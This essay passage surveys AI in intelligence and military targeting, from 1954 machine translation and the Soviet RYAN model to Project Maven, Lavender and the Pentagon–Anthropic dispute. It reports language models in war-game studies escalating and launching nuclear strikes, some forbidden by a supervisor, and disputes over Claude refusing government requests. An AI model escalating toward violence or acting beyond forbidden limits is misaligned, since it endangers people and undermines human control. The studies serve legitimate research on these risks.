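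## Machine translation, RYAN and Raven Sentry: AI in intelligence work

Intelligence analysts can usually take longer than an air defence crew to check a machine's output. But they have more foreign papers, broadcasts and field reports than they can read, often in languages they do not know. In the 1950s the US government worried about how little it knew of Soviet activities, and its agencies began funding research on computer translation from Russian.

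### Six rules and 250 dictionary entries

On 7 January 1954, IBM and Georgetown University showed reporters in New York a computer that translated Russian into English. An operator who knew no Russian fed in sentences on punched cards, and a printer produced the English within seconds. Leon Dostert, who led the Georgetown side, had been Eisenhower's interpreter and had worked for the wartime forerunner of the CIA.

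In *The first public demonstration of machine translation*, Hutchins reconstructs the program from its developers' accounts. The program's dictionary had 250 entries, some whole words and others only stems or endings. Each entry had one or two English equivalents and a set of number codes that determined which of six rules the computer applied and what it looked for in the neighbouring entries. One rule swapped the order of two words, four chose between the two equivalents, and the last printed the first equivalent.

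The Russian stem *ugl-*, for example, can mean "coal" or "angle". Its code made the computer check the next entry, which was the word's ending. The code for the ending *-a* selected the second equivalent, "angle". A separate rule for *-a* then put "of" in front, and the computer printed "of angle". When the ending was *-ya*, the computer translated the stem as "coal".

The rules used at most two or three neighbouring words, so some results were right only because the developers had arranged them. The program translated one Russian verb as either "appears" or "constitutes", depending on the word before it. In "The science of oxygen compounds constitutes an important section of chemistry", the subject is "science", but the program based its choice on "compounds". It got the verb right because someone had given "compounds" the necessary code.

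The demonstration used about 60 sentences, and the team built the dictionary to fit them. The sentences included no questions, negatives or subordinate clauses. Hutchins thinks the program could have handled more chemistry sentences of the same pattern if the team had added words, but could not have grown into a general translator. Dostert predicted that machines might be translating important subjects within five years, perhaps three, and told reporters that 100 rules would be enough for 20,000 words.

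### The ALPAC report

Ten years later, the Department of Defense, the CIA and the National Science Foundation wanted to know what their funding had achieved. The National Academy of Sciences set up the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC) to advise them. ALPAC's *Language and Machines* (1966) concluded that no machine could turn general scientific text into useful English without human editing, and that none would do so soon.

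The committee printed four systems' translations of the same Russian article on space biology. The Air Force's system translated the serotonin in an animal's blood as "gray-fineness" and cells from different tissues as "cages of different fabrics". Another system translated guinea pigs as "maritime piglets". A third often gave several translations at once, such as "onion/bow", so the reader had to choose.

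In a test that ALPAC cited, people who read unedited machine translations of physics papers were 21 per cent slower than people who read human translations, and their comprehension was 29 per cent lower. Editing reduced the comprehension loss from 29 to 13 per cent in physics, but only from 25 to 23 per cent in the earth sciences.

The committee also found no shortage of human translators. The government's Joint Publications Research Service had 4,000 under contract and used about 300 in an average month. It charged $16 per 1,000 English words, while the Air Force was spending about $36 per 1,000 Russian words on edited machine translation that was worse and took an average of 109 days. Some of the evidence suggested that more translation would not have helped, because the agencies had too few analysts to read it.

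ALPAC recommended that the government support computational linguistics as a science, and practical aids for human translators, such as specialised glossaries. It estimated that about $20 million had been spent on machine translation and related subjects over ten years. Hutchins (1996), in *ALPAC*, argues that this figure includes computer equipment and research that had little to do with translation, and that $12 million to $13 million is closer. He also objects that the committee compared general systems' translations of unprepared text with translations of the hand-picked sentences used in 1954.

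US funding for machine translation research was already declining before the report, which hastened the decline. Nelson (1967) reported that the agencies had been losing faith and cutting funds for four or five years, and Georgetown's project had received nothing after 1963. Substantial funding then stopped for about 20 years, and Hutchins holds the report responsible. By autumn 1970, according to Roberts (1974), the federal government was supporting only five projects.

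### Rough translations for expert readers

One of those five was at Wright-Patterson Air Force Base in Ohio, where the Foreign Technology Division studied Soviet science and weapons. The division had put an IBM system into full operation in 1964 and later replaced it with a program called Systran. A report by a working group under the U.S. Air Force (1976) shows what its analysts received:

| Type of translation | Pages of Russian | Approximate cost per 1,000 words |
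|---|---|---|
| Machine, unedited | 20,991 | $8.63 |
| Machine, partly edited | 14,143 | $17.87 |
| Machine, fully edited | 951 | $32.38 |
| Human | 5,013 | $27.28 for a draft, $36.00 finished |

Just over half the pages went to analysts as the computer had produced them, without editing or page layout. In ALPAC's earlier figures, those two steps made up 71 per cent of the cost of a machine translation, so skipping them would have cut the $36 to about $10.

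The number of readers also mattered. ALPAC had counted the time people lost struggling through bad English, and Hutchins explains that on that basis human translation became cheaper once a document had more than 20 readers. An Air Force engineer interested in a Soviet paper on turbine blades might be its only reader. ALPAC was right that the machines could not produce publishable translations, but it underestimated how useful a poor translation could be to an expert.

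By the mid-1980s the Air Force was translating 50,000 to 60,000 pages of Russian a year by machine. Bostad (1986), in *Machine Translation in the USAF*, describes how the division had settled on partial editing. A program marked the places where the translation was most likely to be wrong, such as unknown words, short acronyms and phrases that the computer had moved. Editors checked only those places, about a fifth of the text, and could finish 15 to 20 pages an hour. Analysts could send translations back for more careful editing, but they returned only about 1 per cent. This suggests the quality was good enough for their purposes, though an analyst who knew no Russian could not have spotted a plausible mistake.

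In the 1990s machine translation spread well beyond Ohio. Pedtke (1997), in *U.S. Government Support and Use of Machine Translation*, reports that more than 100,000 people had access to Intelink, the intelligence agencies' classified network, and that its users were running several thousand translations a month. The National Security Agency had its own system for quickly getting the gist of a foreign text. An American analyst could therefore get a crude English version of a foreign document within minutes, long before language models.

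### RYAN: a score for the danger of war

The KGB, the Soviet intelligence and security service, used the name RYAN for both a computer model in Moscow and a worldwide effort to collect signs that the West was preparing for war. The name, which American documents often spell VRYAN, was a Russian acronym for a surprise nuclear missile attack.

The National Interest's *In 1983, America and Russia Almost Slipped Into a Nuclear War* dates the RYAN program to 1979. The program contained more than 40,000 weighted items of military, political and economic data, according to the declassified US review quoted in Business Insider's *In the mid-1980s, the Soviet Union had a computer program*. Soviet specialists chose items they believed had decided the war with Nazi Germany. The model set US strength at 100 and scored Soviet strength as a percentage of that. A score of 70 was comfortable, 60 was acceptable,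 and 40 would have meant dangerous inferiority. By 1984 the score had reportedly fallen to 45.

The score depended on the weights, so it was less objective than it looked. Suppose a much simpler model has only three items, and the Soviet Union stands at 90 per cent of the American level in missiles, 40 per cent in industry and 50 per cent in political stability. If missiles count for half the score, industry for 30 per cent and stability for 20 per cent, the result is 45 + 12 + 10, or 67, which is safe. If a specialist decides that industry matters more than missiles and swaps their weights, the result is 27 + 20 + 10, or 57, which is below the safe level, even though none of the three percentages has changed.

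A more basic flaw was that the model measured capability, but the KGB treated the result as evidence of intent. The model's designers assumed that if the United States became strong enough, it would probably attack without warning, as Germany had in 1941. On that assumption, an American lead in computers or steel made war more likely, whether or not anyone in Washington wanted it.

Bad data could also distort assessments. In late 1983 NATO began deploying Pershing II missiles in West Germany. *The Soviet "War Scare"* (1990), a review by the US President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board (PFIAB), gives their range as 1,800 kilometres, too short to reach Moscow. Warsaw Pact sources gave the range as 2,500 kilometres, which would have put command posts around Moscow within reach and left the leadership about eight minutes' warning.

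### How requests for evidence produced evidence

The KGB's headquarters sent its stations abroad long lists of signs to look for. In London these included lights burning late in government buildings and the price paid to blood donors, although donors in Britain are not paid. Oleg Gordievsky, who became second in command of the London station and was secretly working for Britain, later said that because headquarters had asked for alarming reports, officers sent them without believing them. Headquarters then took the reports as confirmation and asked for more.

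Honest officers could have produced the same effect. If the lights in a ministry are on late one night in ten, and 20 officers report only those nights, headquarters receives many reports of lit windows. It also needs to know how often the windows were dark, and whether the lights were on just as often the year before.

US intelligence agencies may have supplied some of the evidence that RYAN collected. The FBI told PFIAB that the agencies had sometimes given their double agents material on military programmes and strategies that Moscow could have read as preparation for a first strike. The board also found that the KGB's station in the United States had set up a large RYAN unit, which the FBI did not detect at the time.

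### What happened in 1983

In November 1983 NATO held Able Archer, an annual exercise in the procedures for releasing nuclear weapons. This time some US aircraft taxied out of their hangars with realistic dummy warheads. The Soviet Union put air force units in East Germany and Poland on heightened alert. Leonard Perroots, the senior US Air Force intelligence officer in Europe, advised against raising the American alert level in response. The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board (PFIAB) calls his advice fortunate but ill-informed, because nobody had told him how frightened the Soviet leaders might be.

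In May and August 1984, US intelligence told the president it believed "strongly" that Soviet leaders saw no genuine danger of imminent conflict. PFIAB thought the evidence did not justify that confidence. It wanted analysts to set out each plausible explanation with a rough probability and the harm that could follow from wrongly rejecting it. An analyst at the time could reasonably have thought that the Soviet alarm was mostly propaganda. But mistaking real fear for propaganda could have led the United States to hold provocative exercises and made war more likely, while mistaking propaganda for real fear would have done much less harm.

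The review stayed secret until 2015. The National Security Archive (2015), a research group that spent 12 years getting it released, says it shows that the war scare was real. Miles (2020) disagrees in *The War Scare That Wasn't*, finding that RYAN was "nowhere near operational" during Able Archer and that the Warsaw Pact watched the exercise fairly calmly.

Part of the disagreement is about what counts as RYAN. *A Cold War Conundrum*, a CIA study, says that the KGB was already using a computer program for an assessment in early 1981. That could be true even if the full warning system was unfinished in 1983. The requests to KGB stations are better documented than the computer's influence on any Soviet decision. PFIAB called its account, which relied partly on defectors, a plausible interpretation of incomplete evidence. There is good evidence that some Soviet leaders feared an attack, but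 much weaker evidence that a computer score nearly started a war.

### Raven Sentry: forecasting attacks in Afghanistan

Raven Sentry had the narrower task of forecasting insurgent attacks on Afghan district and provincial centres. US intelligence officers in Kabul began developing it in 2019 with help from American technology companies. Colonel Thomas Spahr, an Army intelligence officer who had served in Kabul, described the system in the Army journal *Parameters* in 2024.

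The developers trained the model on records of earlier attacks so it could learn what tended to come before them. It then searched weather data, news reports, social media and commercial satellite images for similar conditions. Attacks were more likely, for example, when the temperature was above 4°C, the moon was dim and there was no rain. Some attacks closely resembled ones Afghan fighters had made against Soviet forces in the 1980s, in the same places and at the same time of year.

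By October 2020 Raven Sentry was reportedly 70 per cent accurate. According to *The Economist* in 2024, this meant that when the system rated an attack's likelihood at 80 to 90 per cent, its highest rating, an attack followed 70 per cent of the time. On the British probability yardstick, that rating corresponds to "highly likely", but a 70 per cent chance is only "likely". Spahr thought the system did about as well as human analysts but worked much faster.

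The figure leaves out the attacks that the system missed. Suppose 20 attacks take place, and the system issues ten top-level warnings, of which seven come true. It is 70 per cent accurate in *The Economist*'s sense, but 13 attacks happened without such a warning.

"70 per cent accurate" could also mean that a system gives the right answer on 70 per cent of days with an attack and 70 per cent of days without one. With the same invented numbers, it would warn of 14 of the 20 attacks and give false alarms on 294 of the 980 quiet days. Only 14 of its 308 warnings, fewer than one in 20, would be right. Soldiers who doubled their guard each time would soon be exhausted or start ignoring the warnings. Overall accuracy is a poor measure of such a system, because a forecaster who never predicted an attack would be right on 98 per cent of days without giving any warning.

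False alarms make up a smaller share of warnings when attacks are more common. With 200 attacks in the same 1,000 forecasts, this second system would issue 140 correct warnings and 240 false ones, so 37 per cent of its warnings would be right. A commander therefore needs to know how often attacks happen, how many warnings come true and how many attacks happen without a warning.

Raven Sentry ended with the American withdrawal in August 2021, too soon to show whether its forecasts would have stayed accurate if the Taliban had learned which signs it used and changed their habits.

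### Language models as readers and research assistants

Software could translate, summarise and search text before language models, but analysts needed separate tools for these tasks, and the results were often crude. The 1954 translation program used a neighbouring word to choose between "coal" and "angle". A language model uses the whole passage, writes readable English and can then answer questions about the text.

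The CIA built a tool called Osiris for analysing open sources such as foreign news. The Associated Press reported that by 2024 thousands of analysts across the US intelligence agencies were using it for summaries with source references and to ask follow-up questions. *MIT Technology Review* reported in 2025 that US Marines in the Pacific had used a similar commercial tool to translate and summarise foreign news and to help draft intelligence reports. The officers still had to check the sources themselves.

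In June 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, then the US director of national intelligence, said that AI had searched files on the Kennedy assassination for material that should stay secret, much faster than people could have by reading every page. The gain in speed is plausible, but accuracy is harder to judge because such statements seldom include a count of what the software missed.

Mistakes are also harder to notice now. Readers could see that "gray-fineness" was the wrong name for a substance in the blood, and the slash in "onion/bow" showed them that the computer had found two possible translations. When a language model gets a sentence wrong, its output is usually still fluent. It can invent a detail, or turn a source's "may have moved" into "moved". If the reader cannot check the original, automation bias becomes a greater danger.

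Using a model to answer questions about a large collection of documents adds another source of error. The software usually searches for passages that seem relevant, and the model writes its answer from those. If the search misses the one report that contradicts the rest, the answer may not mention it. The wording of the question also matters. An analyst who asks for signs that a country is preparing for war will get a list of signs, much as KGB headquarters did, and needs to ask separately for evidence that the country is not preparing for war.

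## Project Maven: from labelling drone video to language models in targeting

By 2017, the US military had too much drone video to watch. That April, Robert Work, then deputy secretary of defense, set up Project Maven so that software could search the video for people and vehicles. The team had six members at first, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. US forces used Maven for years before it included a large language model, so its history helps show what language models have added to targeting.

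Much of that history comes from a book by the journalist Katrina Manson, which Kraus (2026) reviews in *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*. Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who ran Maven until late 2021, had persuaded Work with a demonstration. A colleague of Cukor's had paid a start-up $120,000 to train a model on unclassified drone video, and the model put a white dot on the screen whenever a particular kind of object appeared.

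### How an object detector learns

Maven's detectors learned from images in which people had drawn a box around each vehicle or person and labelled it. They had worked through 150,000 images by December 2017, according to *Project Maven* on Kris Yotam's wiki. Developers test a detector on labelled images that they kept out of its training, because it can do well on the training images by memorising them.

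A trained detector gives each possible object a score. As Grossman and Goldman (2026) explain in *From Data to Victory*, other software acts on any score that crosses a threshold, for instance by drawing a box on an analyst's screen. Suppose a video shows 100 trucks. With a low threshold, the system might mark 80 of them, along with 100 rocks, sheds and shadows. Raising the threshold might reduce those false detections to ten, but also reduce the number of trucks marked to 50.

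This may explain two seemingly conflicting reports about Maven's early trials. Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven* repeats a claim that the software was about 80 per cent accurate a week after combat trials began. Kraus writes that more than half of its detections were wrong. Both would be true at the low threshold in the example, where the detector finds 80 per cent of the trucks but 100 of its 180 detections, or 56 per cent, are wrong.

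Special operations troops in Somalia received the software at the end of 2017, thought it useless and disconnected it. They later found, with a contractor's help, that it was sometimes useful. During one raid it picked out someone hiding in bushes whom the human screeners had all missed.

But detecting a person or vehicle does not establish whether it is hostile. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) describes an attack near the Syrian village of Barisha during the 2019 American raid on Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State. Maven detected a vehicle that the Americans had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it. Barakat, a survivor, says he and two friends were driving home from work at an olive press. Both friends died and Barakat lost an arm. The US military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review.

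Shabibi, writing for the monitoring group Airwars, also looked at Somalia and found that civilian harm increased after Maven arrived, and found no evidence that the software had reduced it. The number of strikes that used Maven is secret, so the increase could have had other causes.

### The protest at Google

Google worked on some of the early algorithms. When Gizmodo revealed this in March 2018, many Google employees protested, and the company decided not to renew its contract. It also published AI principles that included a promise not to build AI for weapons or surveillance.

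The military kept using Google's work after the protest. According to Kraus, the company's algorithms supported operations in Afghanistan until the contract ended in 2019, and another firm then maintained them for the Pentagon. Apple bought that firm in early 2020 and ended its work on Maven. Google dropped its promise about weapons and surveillance less than seven years after making it.

An American drone strike killed ten civilians during the withdrawal from Kabul in 2021. One member of the Maven team later argued that they would have lived if the protest at Google had not delayed the use of AI on drone video. Better detection might have shown the crew that civilians were present, but in Barisha it identified another vehicle for the commander to attack.

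### The Maven Smart System

At first, users saw Maven's detections inside the programs they already used to watch drone video. In 2018 Cukor began working with several organisations, including the data-analysis company Palantir, on a dedicated platform, which became the Maven Smart System. The US Army's 18th Airborne Corps started testing it for targeting in 2020, in a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon.

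*Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) describes how the corps used the system. It gathers data from many sensors and shows friendly forces and possible targets on one map. Detection algorithms highlight objects in images for analysts to review. When an officer selects a target, the software sends a strike request through the chain of command and, if commanders approve it, to a unit that can fire. Analysts can later record the damage in the same system. Staff otherwise do most of this by hand, and the Army units that coordinate artillery and air strikes lack easy access to satellite images.

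The Maven Smart System is a decision-support tool. Object recognition is only one part of it, and much of its benefit comes from moving information between people quickly.

The corps began using the system to help Ukraine after Russia's invasion in February 2022. By May it was frequently sending the Ukrainians the locations of possible targets, which it called "points of interest" to avoid implying that the United States was fighting Russia. It sent 70 on some days and 267 on its busiest, according to Kraus.

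In March 2026 Steve Feinberg, the deputy secretary of defense, ordered that Maven become a "program of record" by the end of the fiscal year, which makes it a core system for the whole military. By then NATO had bought its own version. *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* (Terrill, 2026) reports that about 5,500 Marines used Maven in a single month that summer.

### How accurate was it, and how many people did it replace?

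In tests that Bloomberg reported in 2024, Maven identified objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for analysts working with the 18th Airborne Corps. Much of the training data came from deserts, and the software did worse in other surroundings. Soldiers also told Probasco's team that the software's performance had dropped when the weather changed, and the developers then worked to correct the problem.

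A less accurate detector can still be useful if it covers more ground. Suppose a region contains 1,000 military vehicles, and the analysts have time to search only a tenth of the images. If those images show 100 vehicles and the analysts recognise 84 per cent of them, they find 84. Software that recognises 60 per cent and searches every image finds 600, along with false alarms. If the analysts then check only what the software marked, and again recognise 84 per cent of the real vehicles, they confirm 504. Whether they have time for this depends on the number of false alarms, which the 60 per cent figure doesn't include.

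The best-known claim about Maven is that 20 people did the work of 2,000. The figures come from Probasco, who reports that the 18th Airborne Corps matched the performance of the cell that handled urgent targets in the Iraq war. The Corps had about 20 people in its own cell, while the earlier cell had the benefit of more than 2,000 staff. Republic World's *Maven Smart System Explained* describes the comparison less carefully, as 20 soldiers completing tasks that required 2,000 people during the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

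The corps achieved this in exercises, without enemy fire. The 2,000 may include people who supported the Iraq cell from elsewhere, while the 20 are only those in the corps's cell. Better communications since 2003 would have reduced the number of staff needed even without AI. Probasco left out operational details because the system was still in use, so outsiders can't check how the corps measured performance. The exercises are good evidence of a large reduction in staff, but not of a hundredfold one. They provide no evidence about language models, because the corps relied on object detectors and software for passing requests along.

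Army leaders hoped to go further and make 1,000 targeting decisions an hour, including decisions not to strike. If 20 people shared these equally, each would have 72 seconds per decision. One officer described agreeing with the software in quick succession: "Accept. Accept. Accept." At that speed, automation bias is hard to avoid.

### Lavender and the Gospel

Israel also used AI to find targets on a large scale before language models had a known role in targeting. Its Gospel system recommends buildings and other structures to attack, and its Lavender system identifies people as suspected militants. Aviv Kochavi, the army's former chief of staff, said that a machine produced 100 targets a day during the 2021 war in Gaza, where the army had previously produced about 50 a year.

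The main account of Lavender is an April 2024 report by the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call, based on interviews with six intelligence officers. According to the officers, Lavender compared surveillance data about Gaza's residents with the habits of known militants and gave nearly everyone a rating from 1 to 100. Early in the war that began in October 2023, it marked as many as 37,000 people as suspected militants. The army had checked a sample of several hundred identifications and found that about 10 per cent were wrong. Officers often spent about 20 seconds on each person before approving an attack, mostly to confirm that the target was a man.

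If the error rate was the same for everyone on the list, Lavender wrongly marked about 3,700 people. Twenty seconds per name is far too little time to investigate whether someone belongs to an armed group. At that rate, one officer could have gone through all 37,000 names in about 206 hours, or roughly five working weeks.

The Israeli army denied using AI to identify militants or predict whether someone was one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources and said that analysts had to examine each target independently. The officers gave a detailed account of what they did under pressure, but they spoke anonymously. On the checks, the army described only what its rules required, so its reply does not settle how long they took.

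Before language models arrived, the Israeli systems and Maven already let armed forces produce more targets than people could examine carefully, so a shortage of possible targets was no longer the main constraint on either army.

### Searching the files and proposing targets

An object detector can mark a missile launcher in a photograph, but it cannot process text. A language model can read an intercepted message about where the launcher is going and compare it with other reports.

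Defense officials told Terrill that Maven helps process about 6 million pages of text a day. Reading that much would take 20,000 analysts at 300 pages each. But "process" may mean only that the software indexes most pages so people can find them later.

Anthropic's language model, Claude, became part of Maven under a partnership with Palantir. According to a BBC investigation, republished by MyJoyOnline as *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*, analysts used Maven to organise satellite images and drone footage. They then fed the data to Claude and other language models for tasks that included identifying possible targets. Officials also used Maven to prepare one-page briefs for their superiors.

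In June 2025 the director of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses satellite images, said that it was sending out reports that "no human hands" had helped to produce. Breaking Defense's *Artificial intelligence is everywhere* (2025) also describes DASH-2, an Air Force exercise in which human planners produced three battle plans in 16 minutes and an AI tool produced ten in about eight seconds. The tool was 400 times faster per plan, but some of its plans could not have worked because, for example, they ignored which sensors function in which weather. Checking the plans could take much longer than generating them. If an officer needed ten minutes for each plan, checking all ten would take 100 minutes.

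Search is easier to supervise than target ranking. An officer who asks for every recent report about a depot can open the reports and see whether the answer is right. A ranked list of 300 targets is harder to check, because the ranking depends on judgements about what is important, and the officer can't easily tell what the model left out.

The two uses overlap in practice. Suppose an old report describes a building as a barracks, and a newer one says it became a clinic last year. If the model's summary omits the newer report, an officer may choose the building as a target even though the model never proposed it. A human analyst can make the same mistake, but a model can repeat it across hundreds of briefs before anyone notices.

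### The 2026 Iran war

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. The Washington Post gave the most specific account of Claude's role, which Anews relayed in *US used AI-powered system to identify targets in Iran* (2026). According to two people familiar with the work, Maven and Claude proposed hundreds of targets during preparations for the attack, gave their coordinates and ranked them by importance. The system also assessed strikes afterwards. The newspaper's sources said that US forces had already used Claude in other operations, including the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, but never in a war of this size.

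Many sources, including officials speaking on the record, confirm that US forces used Anthropic's models during the war, and the BBC's sources agree that sorting and analysing intelligence was a large part of the work. The evidence that Claude helped to propose targets is weaker because it comes from anonymous sources, though such sources told both the BBC and The Washington Post that it did. These sources credit Maven and Claude together, and the coordinates could have come from Maven's existing maps and detectors. No public evidence shows that Claude selected a target and had it struck without a human decision.

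US Central Command, which ran the American operations, has confirmed that it used AI tools but has not explained what the commercial ones did. International Business Times Australia's *Palantir's AI Powers US Strikes in Iran War* quotes Palantir executive Louis Mosley as saying that responsibility "always remains with the military organization". The military is responsible for the formal decision, but Mosley's statement does not show how much time anyone had to make it.

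*How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that US and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war and 13,000 within a month. Defense officials say they used Maven to identify and bomb more than 2,000 targets in the first 96 hours. Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, said AI let US forces do more than twice as much per day with far fewer analysts. Palantir sells Maven, and Sankar's comparison with earlier wars cannot separate the effect of Claude from that of the rest of the system. American planners had also probably listed many of Iran's bases and nuclear sites as targets years before the war.

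On the first day, a strike hit a girls' elementary school in the city of Minab and killed 156 civilians, 120 of them children. US officials have told reporters that American forces were involved. Press reports attribute the strike to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. The Pentagon has not published its investigation, so it is unclear whether a language model contributed, or whether staff would have made the same mistake with older software. If the cause was an outdated record, a faster system would only have brought the wrong target to a commander sooner.

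Larry Lewis, who has advised the US government on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that civilian deaths often result from false assumptions that nobody challenges, and that AI can speed up this kind of error. Lewis wants armed forces to check the results of strikes and to ask suppliers for features that protect civilians, which they rarely do. A model that searched for signs of civilians at a proposed target could be as useful as one that searched for more targets.

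Maven may have made each strike cheaper and faster to plan, but the number of targets hit did not decide the war either. By July the head of Central Command, Admiral Brad Cooper, had reportedly told Washington that his forces had mostly exhausted their target list. Yet in late November Iran was still attacking US forces in the region, and few tankers were risking the Strait of Hormuz. Steven Feldstein, a former US official, thinks that leaders confused the speed and scale of strikes with victory.

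### The dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic

The 18th Airborne Corps could ask Maven's contractors to adjust an object detector for bad weather. The Pentagon has less control over a general language model, because the company that trains it also decides what it will refuse to do.

Anthropic had a $200 million Pentagon contract and was the first leading AI company to put models on classified government networks, according to the National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. In September 2025 the Pentagon insisted that Claude be available for "all lawful uses". Anthropic says it agreed to drop every restriction except those on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare, as The Vanguard USA reports in *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. But Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said the company's terms also ruled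 out battlefield management and weapons development, in a television interview quoted in Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The two sides may have been describing different versions of the terms.

The talks failed. On 27 February 2026, a day before the war began, President Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that the government would stop using Anthropic's products. In March Hegseth formally designated the company a supply chain risk, which barred contractors from using Claude in their work for the Pentagon. Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two different laws.

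Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for Anthropic on 27 August. Lin found that the law in the case, which concerns sabotage or subversion by an adversary, did not cover a company enforcing the terms of its contract in good faith. Lin also found that the government had violated the company's freedom of speech. The court's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) calls the government's evidence for its actions "slim".

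On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The second law covers the risk that "any person" might manipulate a product. The majority decided that training Claude to refuse certain tasks counted as manipulation, whatever the motive. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* quotes Judge Gregory Katsas, who thought the Pentagon could reasonably worry that a critical defence system using Claude might "fail to engage". The majority said Claude had already refused some requests from government users.

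Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She argued that Congress wrote the law to stop threats such as sabotage by foreign adversaries, not to punish an American company that openly builds safety restrictions into its products. She warned that contractors would now have to accept the secretary's demands or risk being labelled a security threat.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The September ruling remained in force while the request was pending.

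The Pentagon's difficulty in removing Claude is better evidence of dependence than either side's legal arguments. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026) reports that in mid-March the Pentagon's chief AI officer, Cameron Stanley, said it would take more than a month just to start moving away from the Anthropic products in use against Iran. In September Michael said the Pentagon had completed about 90 per cent of the switch, and that all of Maven had switched months earlier. The BBC's sources contradict his claim about Maven. They said people were still using Claude through Maven, and that the military was using it in operations against Iran as late as the week before the Pentagon announced in October that it had stopped using Claude.

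Lauren Kahn, who worked on the automation bias experiments with aircraft, told the BBC that the delay shows such models are not "plug and play". A new model may answer the same question differently, so staff have to test it on every task where they relied on the old one.

Still, the Pentagon replaced Claude with models from companies including OpenAI and xAI. In *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026), Michael said that relying on one model had been a mistake regardless of the dispute, because any company can fall behind its competitors. He also said Maven's users preferred newer versions of ChatGPT to Claude and found xAI's Grok much faster, though he was defending a switch he had overseen.

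Using several suppliers reduces any one company's power to refuse a task, but it does not give the Pentagon a leading model of its own. Pentagon staff can also still have worse tools than the public. One official told Vincent that 20 minutes with a personal Claude subscription at home could produce as much work as four hours on government systems, where the official could not build AI agents or connect a model to an inbox.

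## Crisis simulations: how language models advise on escalation

An officer who uses a language model to summarise reports about a missile depot can also ask it whether to bomb the depot. Earlier military software could not advise a government on whether to fight. DART could show that a brigade would arrive late, and Patriot could label a radar track. Even RYAN, which added to Soviet fears of a surprise attack, produced only a score.

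A state could therefore endanger itself with its own software, even if no enemy has tampered with it. Suppose staff ask a model for options in a crisis, and its advice leans more towards force than human advisers' would. Leaders who are short of time follow the advice, the other side responds in kind, and a war starts that neither wanted. The model adds to the danger only if its advice is worse than what people would have given.

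### Eight nations run by one model

In July 2023 Bloomberg reported that the US Department of Defense was testing five language models as planners in a simulated conflict. Six months later, *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) described one of the first experiments to measure how such models behave. In each game, one model ran eight invented nations for 14 simulated days. Every day each nation could send messages and take up to three other actions, from a list that included trade deals, cyberattacks and nuclear strikes. The instructions told the model that its actions would have real consequences and did not mention a simulation.

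The team played ten games with each of five models in each of three scenarios. One scenario began quietly, one after an invasion and one after a cyberattack. The researchers scored each action for escalation, from −2 for a peaceful step to 60 for a nuclear attack. Non-violent escalation scored 12 and violence 28. No model showed a statistically significant de-escalation over the 14 simulated days. In the quiet scenario, GPT-3.5's score rose the most, from about 10 points per nation to 26.

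These scores can mislead because they add up everything a nation does. In the quiet scenario, GPT-4 averaged 9.8 points without doing anything violent, while Llama-2-Chat averaged 4.4 even though it sometimes used nuclear weapons. GPT-4 scored higher because it took about three times as many actions.

Counting the nuclear attacks is more informative. GPT-4 and Claude 2.0 launched no nuclear attacks in any scenario. In the quiet scenario, nuclear attacks were only 0.21 per cent of GPT-3.5's actions, but that is an average of 1.2 per game. A version of GPT-4 that had not been trained to follow instructions or avoid harm launched about 20 per game.

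The models also had to write down their reasoning before acting. GPT-3.5, playing a nation called Red, attacked its rival Purple to remove Purple's new nuclear weapons and "establish Red's dominance in the region". The base version of GPT-4, which had only its initial training, once reasoned, "We have it! Let's use it." Armies are unlikely to buy that version, so its results mostly show how much further training matters.

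All five models are now obsolete, but *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes a 2025 study of 12 newer models with similar results, including nuclear strikes that a supervisor had forbidden.

### Experts and models in the same war game

In *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) gave the same war game to 214 national security experts, in 48 teams, and to three OpenAI models. The players advised the US president during a fictional confrontation with China near Taiwan. They first set the rules for using a new AI weapon, then learned that it had misfired and caused Chinese casualties, and had to plan what to do next. Their options ran from diplomacy to invasion but did not include nuclear weapons.

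GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the experts did. For GPT-4 the number was ten, and for GPT-4o it was nine. The study had only 48 human teams, so it could have missed modest differences, and the real agreement may be lower. Among the clear differences, the models were more likely than the experts to order forces to hold fire unless fired upon, but GPT-4 and GPT-4o were also more willing to use the AI weapon for automated targeting.

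Instructions could backfire. GPT-3.5 became more likely to fire on Chinese vessels when the researchers included the president's priorities, which were to protect American lives, limit damage to the US ships and avoid escalating the crisis.

The researchers also had each model write a discussion among the members of its team. The simulated members rarely disagreed, even when the instructions told them to, so a commander who asked one of these models for a debate would probably have got several speakers with the same opinion. Describing all the members as "strict pacifists" or "aggressive sociopaths" made no significant difference to what they chose.

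### Nuclear crises with newer models

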